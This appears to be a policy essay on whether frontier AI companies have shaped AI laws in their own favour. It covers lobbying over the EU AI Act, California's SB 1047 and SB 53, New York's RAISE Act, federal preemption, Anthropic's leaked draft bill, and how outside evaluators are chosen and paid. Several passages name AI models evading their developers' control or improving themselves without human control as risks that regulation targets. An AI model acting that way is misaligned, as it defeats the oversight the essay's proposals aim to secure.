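To show capture by displacement, an investigator would also need evidence of purpose, such as an email proposing a promise to prevent a bill, and evidence of effect, such as a legislator citing the promise as a reason to drop the bill. The House committee found documents at Boeing that showed purpose. For the White House and Seoul commitments, the evidence so far is timing and motive. Wei and colleagues also warn that accusing an industry of capture while the rules are still under debate can be premature and confusing.

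There is more evidence for the second route, in which the promise becomes the rule. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's and New York's laws on frontier AI and for the EU's AI Act. Compared with having no law, this moved policy toward the public interest, because a legal duty to follow a framework is stricter than a promise that a company can drop. It can still be seen as capture of the agenda, since lawmakers started from what the companies were already willing to do, and the companies had chosen the thresholds. But lawmakers often begin with existing practice, and this would have moved policy away from the public interest only if the companies had talked lawmakers out of something stronger.

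Anthropic also deals with legal requirements in documents separate from its voluntary safety policy, which it says it wants to keep focused on the risks it considers most important. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker framework for legal compliance, and that this framework contains nothing binding about models used inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei defended both the framework and the removal of the pledge to pause as necessary for flexibility.

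Flexibility is useful when nobody knows which tests will matter next year. But if Calvin is right about the contents, the state enforces a different document from the one the public reads, and Anthropic can still withdraw the more demanding promises. A law that enforces whatever a company writes also lets the company loosen its own duties by editing the document, without persuading any official. That would have much the same effect as corrosive capture. Whether it meets the definition depends on how the law came to be written that way and on what the companies asked for during drafting.

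## How AI companies have tried to shape binding laws

Letters, position papers and the occasional leaked draft show some of what companies ask lawmakers for. If earlier and later versions of a bill are also available, an investigator can check whether the text changed the way a company wanted, roughly as Wagner and colleagues did for air pollution rules. The record for AI is less complete, and it shows different companies, and sometimes a single company, pushing in different directions.

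### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

OpenAI lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act before it had released ChatGPT. In September 2022 it sent European officials a white paper on the draft law. Time magazine obtained the paper through a freedom of information request and reported on it in June 2023. Legislators were considering an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for genuine human work. OpenAI argued that a separate rule on labelling AI-generated content would be enough. It also argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not itself high-risk, although people could use it for high-risk purposes.

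The version of the AI Act the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It gave their makers a separate, shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing the use of copyrighted training material. OpenAI got much of what it wanted, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction. Their argument also had some merit, because the danger from a general-purpose model depends partly on what people use it for.

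That November the French, German and Italian governments tried to replace binding duties for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising start-up to protect. The attempt failed, and the final Act kept binding duties, with stricter ones for the most capable models. The companies' lobbying probably lightened the law's requirements, but it didn't get general-purpose models exempted.

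Eight months after the white paper, Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license AI systems. His request was more consistent with OpenAI's position in Europe than it may seem, because the licence would have applied only above a certain level of capability. But strict rules for future systems and light ones for existing products are also convenient for a company that sells those products. In the same month as his Senate testimony, Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within days.

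A wider group supported postponing the Act's high-risk duties, most of which moved from August 2026 to December 2027. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, then proposed a delay in November. Most of the signatories build AI into other products or use it in their business, and the delay did not cover the separate duties of frontier developers. Sweden's prime minister had also called for a pause, and the technical standards were not ready.

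It is therefore hard to say how much the companies' letter mattered. Company employees and consultants hold most of the identified seats on the committee that was late with the standards. A late standard can therefore benefit the people writing it, but that alone isn't evidence that they stalled.

### California's SB 1047

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law provides better evidence of who changed what. In 2024, state senator Scott Wiener proposed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes.

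The LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments* explains that, under the bill as it stood that summer, the attorney general could bring a civil action to enforce any provision. The state could therefore have sued before anyone was hurt. In July Anthropic wrote to Wiener that the bill should rely on deterrence instead, and asked him to "focus the bill on holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes".

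Legislators moved partway toward this in August. The amended bill let the attorney general seek penalties only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, though the state could still ask a court to order a company to comply. Legislators also dropped a planned state agency for frontier models, another change Anthropic had asked for. Wiener said publicly that he had accepted a number of Anthropic's proposals, but not all.

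More than two years later, Amodei described his own part in this. According to the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 (*网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案*, 2026), he wrote that the large AI companies intensely disliked the bill, and that he expected a veto unless at least one of them was neutral or supportive. He drafted several alternative structures for the bill and discussed them with the sponsor's team. He also wrote most of the letter proposing amendments and called the governor to restate the company's position.

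This case meets part of the three-part test unusually well, because the company's action is on record and the bill's author has confirmed its effect. It is harder to judge whether the change went against the public interest. People who think catastrophes must be prevented, because nobody can pay for them afterwards, will say it did, while those who think the state would have enforced bad safety practices in 2024 will disagree.

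Amodei said he intended to save the bill, and softening a bill can help the public if it makes the bill more likely to pass. To use invented numbers, if the original bill had a 10 percent chance of becoming law and would have brought a net benefit of 60 a year, its expected benefit was 6 a year. An amended version with a 30 percent chance and a net benefit of 40 would have doubled that to 12. But a company that just wanted a weaker law could make the same argument, and Amodei was writing long afterwards, in reply to critics.

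Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill on September 29, 2024, although Anthropic had told him that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, but so had Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Newsom said the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models and did not account for whether a model was used in a risky setting.

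Newsom may well have believed this. It would have been an odd reason to give if he had only wanted to please the big developers, since it invites a law that covers more companies. He may also have worried about driving away an industry that pays a great deal of tax in California. That would be business influence without any lobbying, and it is difficult to distinguish from a governor's ordinary concern for the state's economy.

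### SB 53 and the audits that disappeared

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts what California should do instead. One of the group's leaders was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the scholar whose chapter on tobacco Wallach criticized. The group recommended more transparency, and Wiener built SB 53 largely around disclosure. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 three weeks earlier. It wrote that the bill would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier developers already followed, and it approved of the exemptions for start-ups. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had suggested that a large company might want this kind of law. Anthropic gave up little by endorsing the bill. Still, companies trying to avoid regulation would not normally welcome a law that exposed them to fines.

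In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom for lighter rules, under which the state would treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law grants only a small part of this, by letting the state accept federal rules for reporting serious incidents in place of its own.

The most important change came that September, when legislators removed a requirement for outside audits that would have applied from 2030. Technology companies had a motive to seek the deletion, since they had fought similar requirements elsewhere, but the text alone doesn't show who asked for it. A recent veto may also have given Wiener a reason to drop the requirement.

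### New York's RAISE Act, as passed and as signed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after its sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE as passed (June 2025) | RAISE as signed and amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
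| Developers with the main duties | Those whose model took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Those that had spent over $100 million training frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Main duty | Safety plan, shutdown ability, audits and reasonable care | Publish and follow a safety framework | Safety plan, and no release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish and follow a safety framework |
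| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the computing cost of training, then 30 percent | $1 million for each violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The largest loss was the removal of the ban on releasing a dangerous model. Under the version the legislature passed, a court could have ruled that a company's own judgement of acceptable risk was unreasonable, whereas the amended version mostly requires the company to follow its own framework. The fines also fell by 90 percent. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the amended law fully covers, the maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

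New York's law kept some provisions that California's didn't have. Its reporting deadline is much shorter, and the amended law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee frontier developers. The sponsors presented the outcome as a victory over companies that had tried to kill the bill, which it was compared with having no law.

The legislature's text is a reasonable account of the public interest for the three-part test, since elected representatives had voted for it, though it is less authoritative than the statutes Carpenter had in mind because the governor had not signed it. Measured against that text, policy moved toward the industry. Technology groups had lobbied against the bill, and in November 2025 Leading the Future, a political committee, announced that it would oppose the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who had sponsored the bill in the state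 assembly. The committee's funders include Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

The case is weak on causation. Hochul said she wanted a common benchmark with California, which is a sensible way to spare companies two different sets of paperwork. President Trump had also just signed an executive order threatening states over their AI laws. She might have demanded the same changes even if no company had contacted her office. But harmonizing with California did not require her to remove the ban on dangerous releases, since companies could have obeyed both a stricter New York law and California's.

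An investigator could learn more from the drafts that passed between Hochul's office, the sponsors and the lobbyists. If her proposed wording matched a trade association's, that would be strong evidence of influence. Without such evidence, corrosive capture is plausible here but unproven. Even if it were proved, it would probably be weak capture, because the amended law still seems better than no law.

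### The fight over preemption

An AI company can seek federal preemption, in which Congress overrides state laws, instead of lobbying fifty state legislatures. OpenAI asked the White House for this in March 2025. It proposed that developers work with the federal government voluntarily and get relief from the hundreds of AI bills pending in the states. This would have replaced binding rules with a voluntary arrangement, so it is among the clearest public requests for weaker oversight by a frontier developer.

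The House of Representatives soon passed a budget bill with a ten-year freeze on state AI rules. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* describes Amodei's guest essay in The New York Times that June, which urged Congress to require transparency from AI companies instead. The Senate removed the freeze by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic was on the winning side, but so were senators from both parties and many state officials who wanted to keep their powers. The large margin suggests that Amodei's essay was not decisive.

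Trump then turned to an executive order in December 2025. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so this one told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome and to attach conditions to some federal broadband money. The order called for advisers, including David Sacks, to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws. Preemption clearly had support inside the White House, regardless of what the companies asked for.

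A case in Utah shows how much the administration's own view can matter. State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, sponsored a frontier AI bill in 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it. Anthropic had pushed for stronger laws in several states, and Amodei named Utah as one of them. The federal government therefore stopped a safety bill that at least one of the companies it would have bound seems to have wanted. Other companies may have encouraged the White House, but the industry was not the only powerful actor in this case.

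Congress is now mostly debating what states should get in return for giving up their laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June 2026 that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. But LawAI, a research group on AI law, notes that the draft also authorized $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put the centre in charge of a system of independent verification.

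*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) describes a Senate draft that made a similar trade. The bill would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws. Such a law could be stricter than anything a state has passed. As with the bank regulators' rulings on state mortgage laws, the effect of overriding state rules depends largely on what replaces them.

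### Spending on elections and lobbying

Official filings show how much companies spend to influence policy, but rarely what they ask for in private. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic's reported spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. These are small sums for companies of their size, and one would expect more lobbying as Congress takes up more AI bills.

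Spending on elections is much larger. Leading the Future, which favours a single national framework and opposes what it considers excessive state regulation, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. So money from people who profit from frontier AI has paid for campaigns both for and against regulating it. Brockman gave his money personally, so it is hard to treat the donation as OpenAI's policy, but voters and legislators are unlikely to ignore his job there.

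By late 2026, more than a year after Leading the Future launched, it had not yet achieved its main goal of getting Congress to preempt state AI laws. In Utah, Fiefia sponsored a frontier AI bill and still went on to unseat a sitting state senator of his own party. But the spending may have an effect that election results don't show, because legislators who see a committee spend millions against a colleague may decide not to sponsor such a bill themselves. The three-part test would probably miss this effect, since there would be no vote to count or text to compare.

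### Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill attracted attention because it seemed to ask for weaker powers than Anthropic had requested in public. In June, Amodei had set out the company's policy in an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and a longer document, the Advanced AI Framework. The main request was for governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments, The Next Web reported. According to Quartz (2026), the company also said that state laws should stay unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's proposal.

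The leaked text did contain a power to block models, but with many conditions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describe how it would work:

1. An independent evaluator registers with the Commerce Department and periodically assesses a developer and its frontier models. The developer may pay for this, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result.
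2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of the kind the bill lists, it must tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
3. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.
4. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.
5. Commerce can then ask a federal court in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and must make the case itself.
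6. No other federal department, agency or officer may suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

The 72-hour rule is weaker than it sounds because the 72 hours begin when the assessment ends. An evaluator who found something alarming on the first day of a four-week assessment could wait about a month and still meet the deadline.

Anthropic took the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion from California's SB 53, where they help define which risks a developer has to plan for, and used them in its own draft to set when the government may step in. A high threshold is less worrying in a law about planning, where a company can prepare for smaller disasters too, than in a law that stops the government from acting until a very large disaster is imminent.

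Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complained that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. His criticism of the wording is fair, but a judge would presumably consider that harm anyway, since the purpose of Commerce's case would be to prove an imminent danger.

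The preemption clause covered state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It would have overridden the main provisions of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a newer Illinois law. States could have kept their laws on child safety and civil rights, but they could not have suspended a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this might make it harder for any court to stop a model.

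### How the draft compared with the FRONTIER Act

Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July 2026 with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the act as a stand-alone bill drawn from their larger draft. Its duties grow with the developer's size and include independent audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reports, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

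| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Register with Commerce and can certify themselves | Have to meet standards and get a licence |
| Stopping a dangerous model | Commerce must persuade a federal judge | The government can stop its deployment |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden, and states may not suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Overridden in much the same areas, without that extra bar |
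| Security, containment failures and automated AI research | Stronger, in Hashim's view | Weaker, in Hashim's view |

The missing licence matters because developers can choose their evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Hashim also objected that the draft never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the draft also overrode state laws, only Congress could have made the rules stricter, and Congress is slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

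Anthropic had an obvious reason to want a narrow blocking power. Over the summer, the government had used export controls to shut down two of its most advanced models, after what Politico described as a whirlwind of phone calls between officials and company executives. After that experience, Anthropic may sincerely believe that a judge should be involved, but it would also save a great deal of money if the government found it harder to order another shutdown. Either motive could explain the clause, so we can't tell from the clause which one mattered more.

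### The company's reply

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered critics of the company's draft bill in a long post. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the post at length and disputes nearly all of it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said Anthropic had translated its published framework into legislative language for a small number of congressional offices, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He said the draft's preemption wording would change to leave states a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut a model down. He also pointed out that some members of Congress won't support a bill unless it limits regulation in some way.

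Cimino compared the court procedure for blocking a model to the way the government handles urgent workplace or chemical dangers. Mowshowitz accepted that a workplace regulator also goes to court, and can get a temporary order without notifying the company first. But he thought the comparison failed because a mistake with frontier AI might be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards. His view is persuasive for the worst dangers but less so for ordinary ones, where an official who can shut down a company's main product on suspicion has a powerful means of extracting favours from it.

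Cimino added that the draft would not replace the government's other national security powers or export controls. That is hard to reconcile with wording that barred every other federal agency and officer from suspending a model. A court might read the bar to cover only suspensions for the listed safety risks, but a company worried about abuse of export controls would surely argue for a broader reading.

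### Amodei's November plan and later statement

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published an outline of a much stronger law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit to stop AI systems from improving themselves without human control, and government measures to control the pace of frontier AI development. The plan included a power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic itself promised to try a shorter wait of 14 days.

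Amodei's position on preemption had moved furthest from the leaked text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also wrote that obeying an AI safety law should not protect a company from being sued, which answers part of Erickson's complaint that he was silent on liability. But he wanted liability to depend on fault, so a company that had taken reasonable care would not have to pay for an accident.

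One could read the change as a company improving its policy after criticism, or as a company asking for strict rules in essays and lenient ones in private. Bullock leaned toward the second reading, writing in December that Anthropic's leaders had always been good at saying sensible things about legislation, but that it was time to judge the company by its actions.

Amodei replied on December 7 that the leaked text was not even a first draft of a bill, and that he had never read it because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. If it had been, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington talking to members of Congress. He took responsibility for two mistakes: his team had packaged the language so that it looked like a complete bill, and had written the preemption clause too broadly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative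 Text* (2026) reports that he said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

This fits awkwardly with the company's statement in October, when a spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented Anthropic's published proposals and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Perhaps the spokesperson was defending the ideas while Amodei was disowning the wording. But legislators who received the document couldn't have known that the chief executive hadn't read it, so to them it was what Anthropic wanted.

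Some social media users criticized Amodei's statement from the opposite direction, asking why the head of a private company was drafting American laws at all. Some accused him of trying to suppress open models that compete with Anthropic's. The leaked text is poor evidence for that accusation. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to burden its competitors, it would have had little reason to let evaluators certify themselves or to make it so hard to block models.

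The draft also fails the three-part test for corrosive capture, because Congress has not enacted it and policy has not changed. It does show that one company's requests can differ widely from place to place. Amodei says Anthropic pressed Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts for laws stronger than SB 53, and he believes the company played a key role in passing the country's strongest one, in Illinois. The text his staff gave to Congress would have overridden much of that Illinois law only months after the governor signed it.

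## Who chooses and pays the auditors

A regulator needs frontier developers' knowledge of their models, but it doesn't have to accept their conclusions. Boeing chose and paid the people who checked the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf, and Anthropic's leaked draft would have let developers pay their own evaluators. The best evidence on whether these arrangements distort the results comes from factories in India.

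### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The formal safeguards were strong. The regulator could ban an auditor for a false report, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

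Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
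2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution. When the colleges took their own readings at such plants, 59 percent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

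Many of the false readings were just below the limit, but actual pollution, as measured by the repeat readings, did not cluster there. This is evidence against two other explanations for the pattern. Plants might have reported honestly after cleaning up only as much as they had to, or industry might have persuaded the regulator to set the limit at a level plants could just meet, which would have been a sign of regulatory capture.

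About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants, so plants had good reason to fear an honest report.

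Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They can largely rule out that the new rules just attracted better auditors, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones.

There are also good reasons to think the parts depend on each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI evaluator makes a profit of $1 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the work for five years. If a harsh report brings a 50 percent chance of losing the client, honesty costs the evaluator an expected $2.5 million. Suppose also that a recheck always exposes a false report, and that exposure would end the evaluator's whole business, worth $15 million. If inspectors recheck a fifth of reports, lying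 costs an expected $3 million, slightly more than honesty. If they recheck a tenth, lying costs only $1.5 million, so the evaluator makes more money by being lenient. But if someone other than the developer assigns the evaluator, a harsh report no longer puts the contract at risk, and even rare rechecks can be enough to deter false reports.

Higher pay alone probably achieves little. Duflo and colleagues cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

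### When borrowers pay for their own credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues describe two studies of the resulting conflict of interest. In one, Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

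Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one credit rating agency's ratings of complex securities built from bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore already employed people who could see the problem.

Neither study was an experiment, and companies that bring an agency a lot of business may simply be harder to rate. Still, comparing ratings of the same company, or teams at the same agency, rules out many other explanations.

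Governments have mostly kept the payment system unchanged. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge for their ratings upfront. A client could no longer withhold the fee after a bad rating, but it could still use another agency next time. In 2002 Congress created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies. It did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the financial markets regulator had testified in favour of that.

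### What Illinois requires and Massachusetts proposes

Illinois's new law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to have an annual outside audit from 2028. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a similar requirement that also calls for an outside evaluation of the models themselves at least every 120 days. The table compares both requirements with the Gujarat experiment, using the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the amendment in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026).

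| | Gujarat, new rules | Illinois audit | Massachusetts evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | Researchers, at random | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays | A central fund | The developer | The developer, unless the state arranges other funding |
| Access | The plant and its emissions | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | The same, plus the most capable models and answers to questions |
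| Who rechecks the work | Engineering colleges, for a fifth of readings | No required recheck | No required recheck, but the attorney general may publish ratings of evaluators |
| Who can act on a bad result | The regulator, by fining or closing the plant | The attorney general, by seeking fines | The state can't use the findings to halt development |

Illinois bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. Charging upfront for a credit rating gives much the same protection. A developer that dislikes an audit still has to pay for it but can hire a different auditor the next year.

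The audit covers whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure. The developer writes the framework, so a company could pass with a weak one. But the same part of the law forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could check whether a company's public reassurances match its own test results. That would be more useful than confirming that the company followed its procedures. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which may include many optimistic claims.

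The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and limit note-taking. Illinois officials may see less, because the developer only has to send them a copy of the audit report that it has redacted itself, within limits set by the law. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An attorney general who suspects a serious problem may therefore have to start from the developer's redacted copy.

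The Massachusetts evaluation would move more of the judgement outside the company. Evaluators would assess for themselves each type of catastrophic risk and the models' ability to automate AI research. They would also have to review the developer's risk report and state whether they disagreed with it and whether its redactions were appropriate. They would publish their findings themselves.

The proposal could also lead to something closer to the Gujarat system. The attorney general would have a year to produce a plan that included standards for evaluators, a study of licensing them, and government or pooled funding if legislators provided the money. Until then, developers would pay evaluators market rates. Evaluators would have to certify their independence to the attorney general and disclose their funding and any other recent work for the developer. The text forbids "financial, operational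 or management dependence" on the developer but doesn't define how much income from one client counts as dependence. For example, an evaluator with three equal clients would lose a third of its revenue if one left.

Publicity would be the main sanction in Massachusetts, and it can be effective. Moss and Carpenter cite research on cases in which horror stories in the press preceded laws that industry opposed. For example, Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste in 1980, over the chemical industry's objections, after national coverage of the contamination at Love Canal in New York. But a technical disagreement about a risk estimate is much less vivid than a poisoned neighbourhood, so most evaluations would probably get little attention.

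### The companies' positions and the bill's status

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported, but they disagree about the Massachusetts proposal. Anthropic called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. OpenAI wants states to follow Illinois and warns that the evaluations Massachusetts proposes would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. Google also opposes the Massachusetts proposal, while safety groups support it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

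Fowler's comparison fairly describes the extra work, but a buyer who worried that an engine might explode would also want it inspected. OpenAI's point about delay is weaker, because the amendment schedules evaluations without requiring a release to wait for one. Evaluators would still take up staff time, though, and a company might prefer to hold back a model until it knew their findings.

Each position suits the company that holds it. Anthropic already publishes regular risk reports and has let METR review parts of them, so the law would require less new work from it than from most competitors. OpenAI would rather be audited against rules it largely writes itself than have an outsider judge its models. Anthropic was also circulating the draft federal bill that would have overridden state laws on outside evaluation, so its support for the Massachusetts law would have had little effect if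 Congress had passed that bill.

The proposal may well fail without anyone voting against it. It is part of a large economic development bill, and the version that the state House passed by 148 votes to 2 contains no frontier AI rules. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that negotiators from the two chambers, including Barry Finegold, the senator who sponsored the AI provisions, have had the bill since July 30 and still had not reached agreement in early December. *Lower your expectations* (Lisinski, 2026) reports that the House majority leader doubts legislators will finish all the bills under negotiation, and that any that don't reach Governor Maura Healey by January 5, 2027 will expire. Healey would also have to agree to the AI rules, which she did not include in her own proposal. If the rules are dropped, that alone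 won't show that OpenAI or Google got them removed.

### Defences inside the government

Even an honest audit does little if the officials who receive it can't understand it or don't want to act. Moss and Carpenter's list of defences against capture includes several meant for this problem.

An agency with its own experts can question an evaluation instead of just filing it. In his chapter on public health agencies in Moss and Carpenter's book, Cuéllar found that the Food and Drug Administration and two similar agencies had kept more distance from the industries they regulated than the federal firearms bureau had from gun dealers. He credited this partly to their scientific expertise. Gun politics could also explain much of the difference, so the evidence is suggestive at best. McCarty recommends giving regulators career paths that depend less on the industry, which seems particularly important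 in AI, where an official's next employer could easily be a developer.

Academics could help too, but they aren't necessarily independent. AI companies give many of them research money or computing power. Luigi Zingales, another contributor to the book, asks whether industry has captured parts of his own profession, economics. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend independent funding for AI experts, as well as more expertise in government and civil society.

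Kwak's idea of an official devil's advocate is cheap and could counter cultural capture, because a person paid to disagree doesn't have to risk a friendship or a promotion. But FAA managers overruled their own experts' objections to Boeing's designs, so the right to object isn't enough. A devil's advocate at an AI regulator would need at least a right to a written answer, and preferably a right to publish the objection if no answer came.

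A regulator could also ignore an audit that finds violations. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz, who proposed that the White House review agencies' inaction, think industry would find its review office hard to capture because the office deals with every subject. But the office has no authority over a state attorney general, and courts are a limited substitute. Judges can review a decision only after an agency has made it and someone with the right to sue has brought a case. Private citizens can't sue under the Illinois law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Illinois could require its attorney general to publish a response to every audit that found a serious violation. The law already requires an annual report from the state's emergency agency, but that report covers safety incidents and doesn't have to mention audits.

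Dividing authority between regulators can make capture harder, because a company has to win over more than one of them. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort add that a regulator who holds only part of the information has less to offer a company in a corrupt deal. McCarty's work points to a serious drawback in complex industries, where the problem is often that regulators know too little. If a government has 30 people who understand frontier models and splits them among three agencies, each agency may rely more on the companies.

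The best way to divide authority over AI is probably to separate tasks that need little technical skill from those that need a lot. One office could assign and pay evaluators, and another, with most of the experts, could read their reports and decide what to do. A developer that became friendly with the experts still could not choose its evaluator.

### The shortage of evaluators

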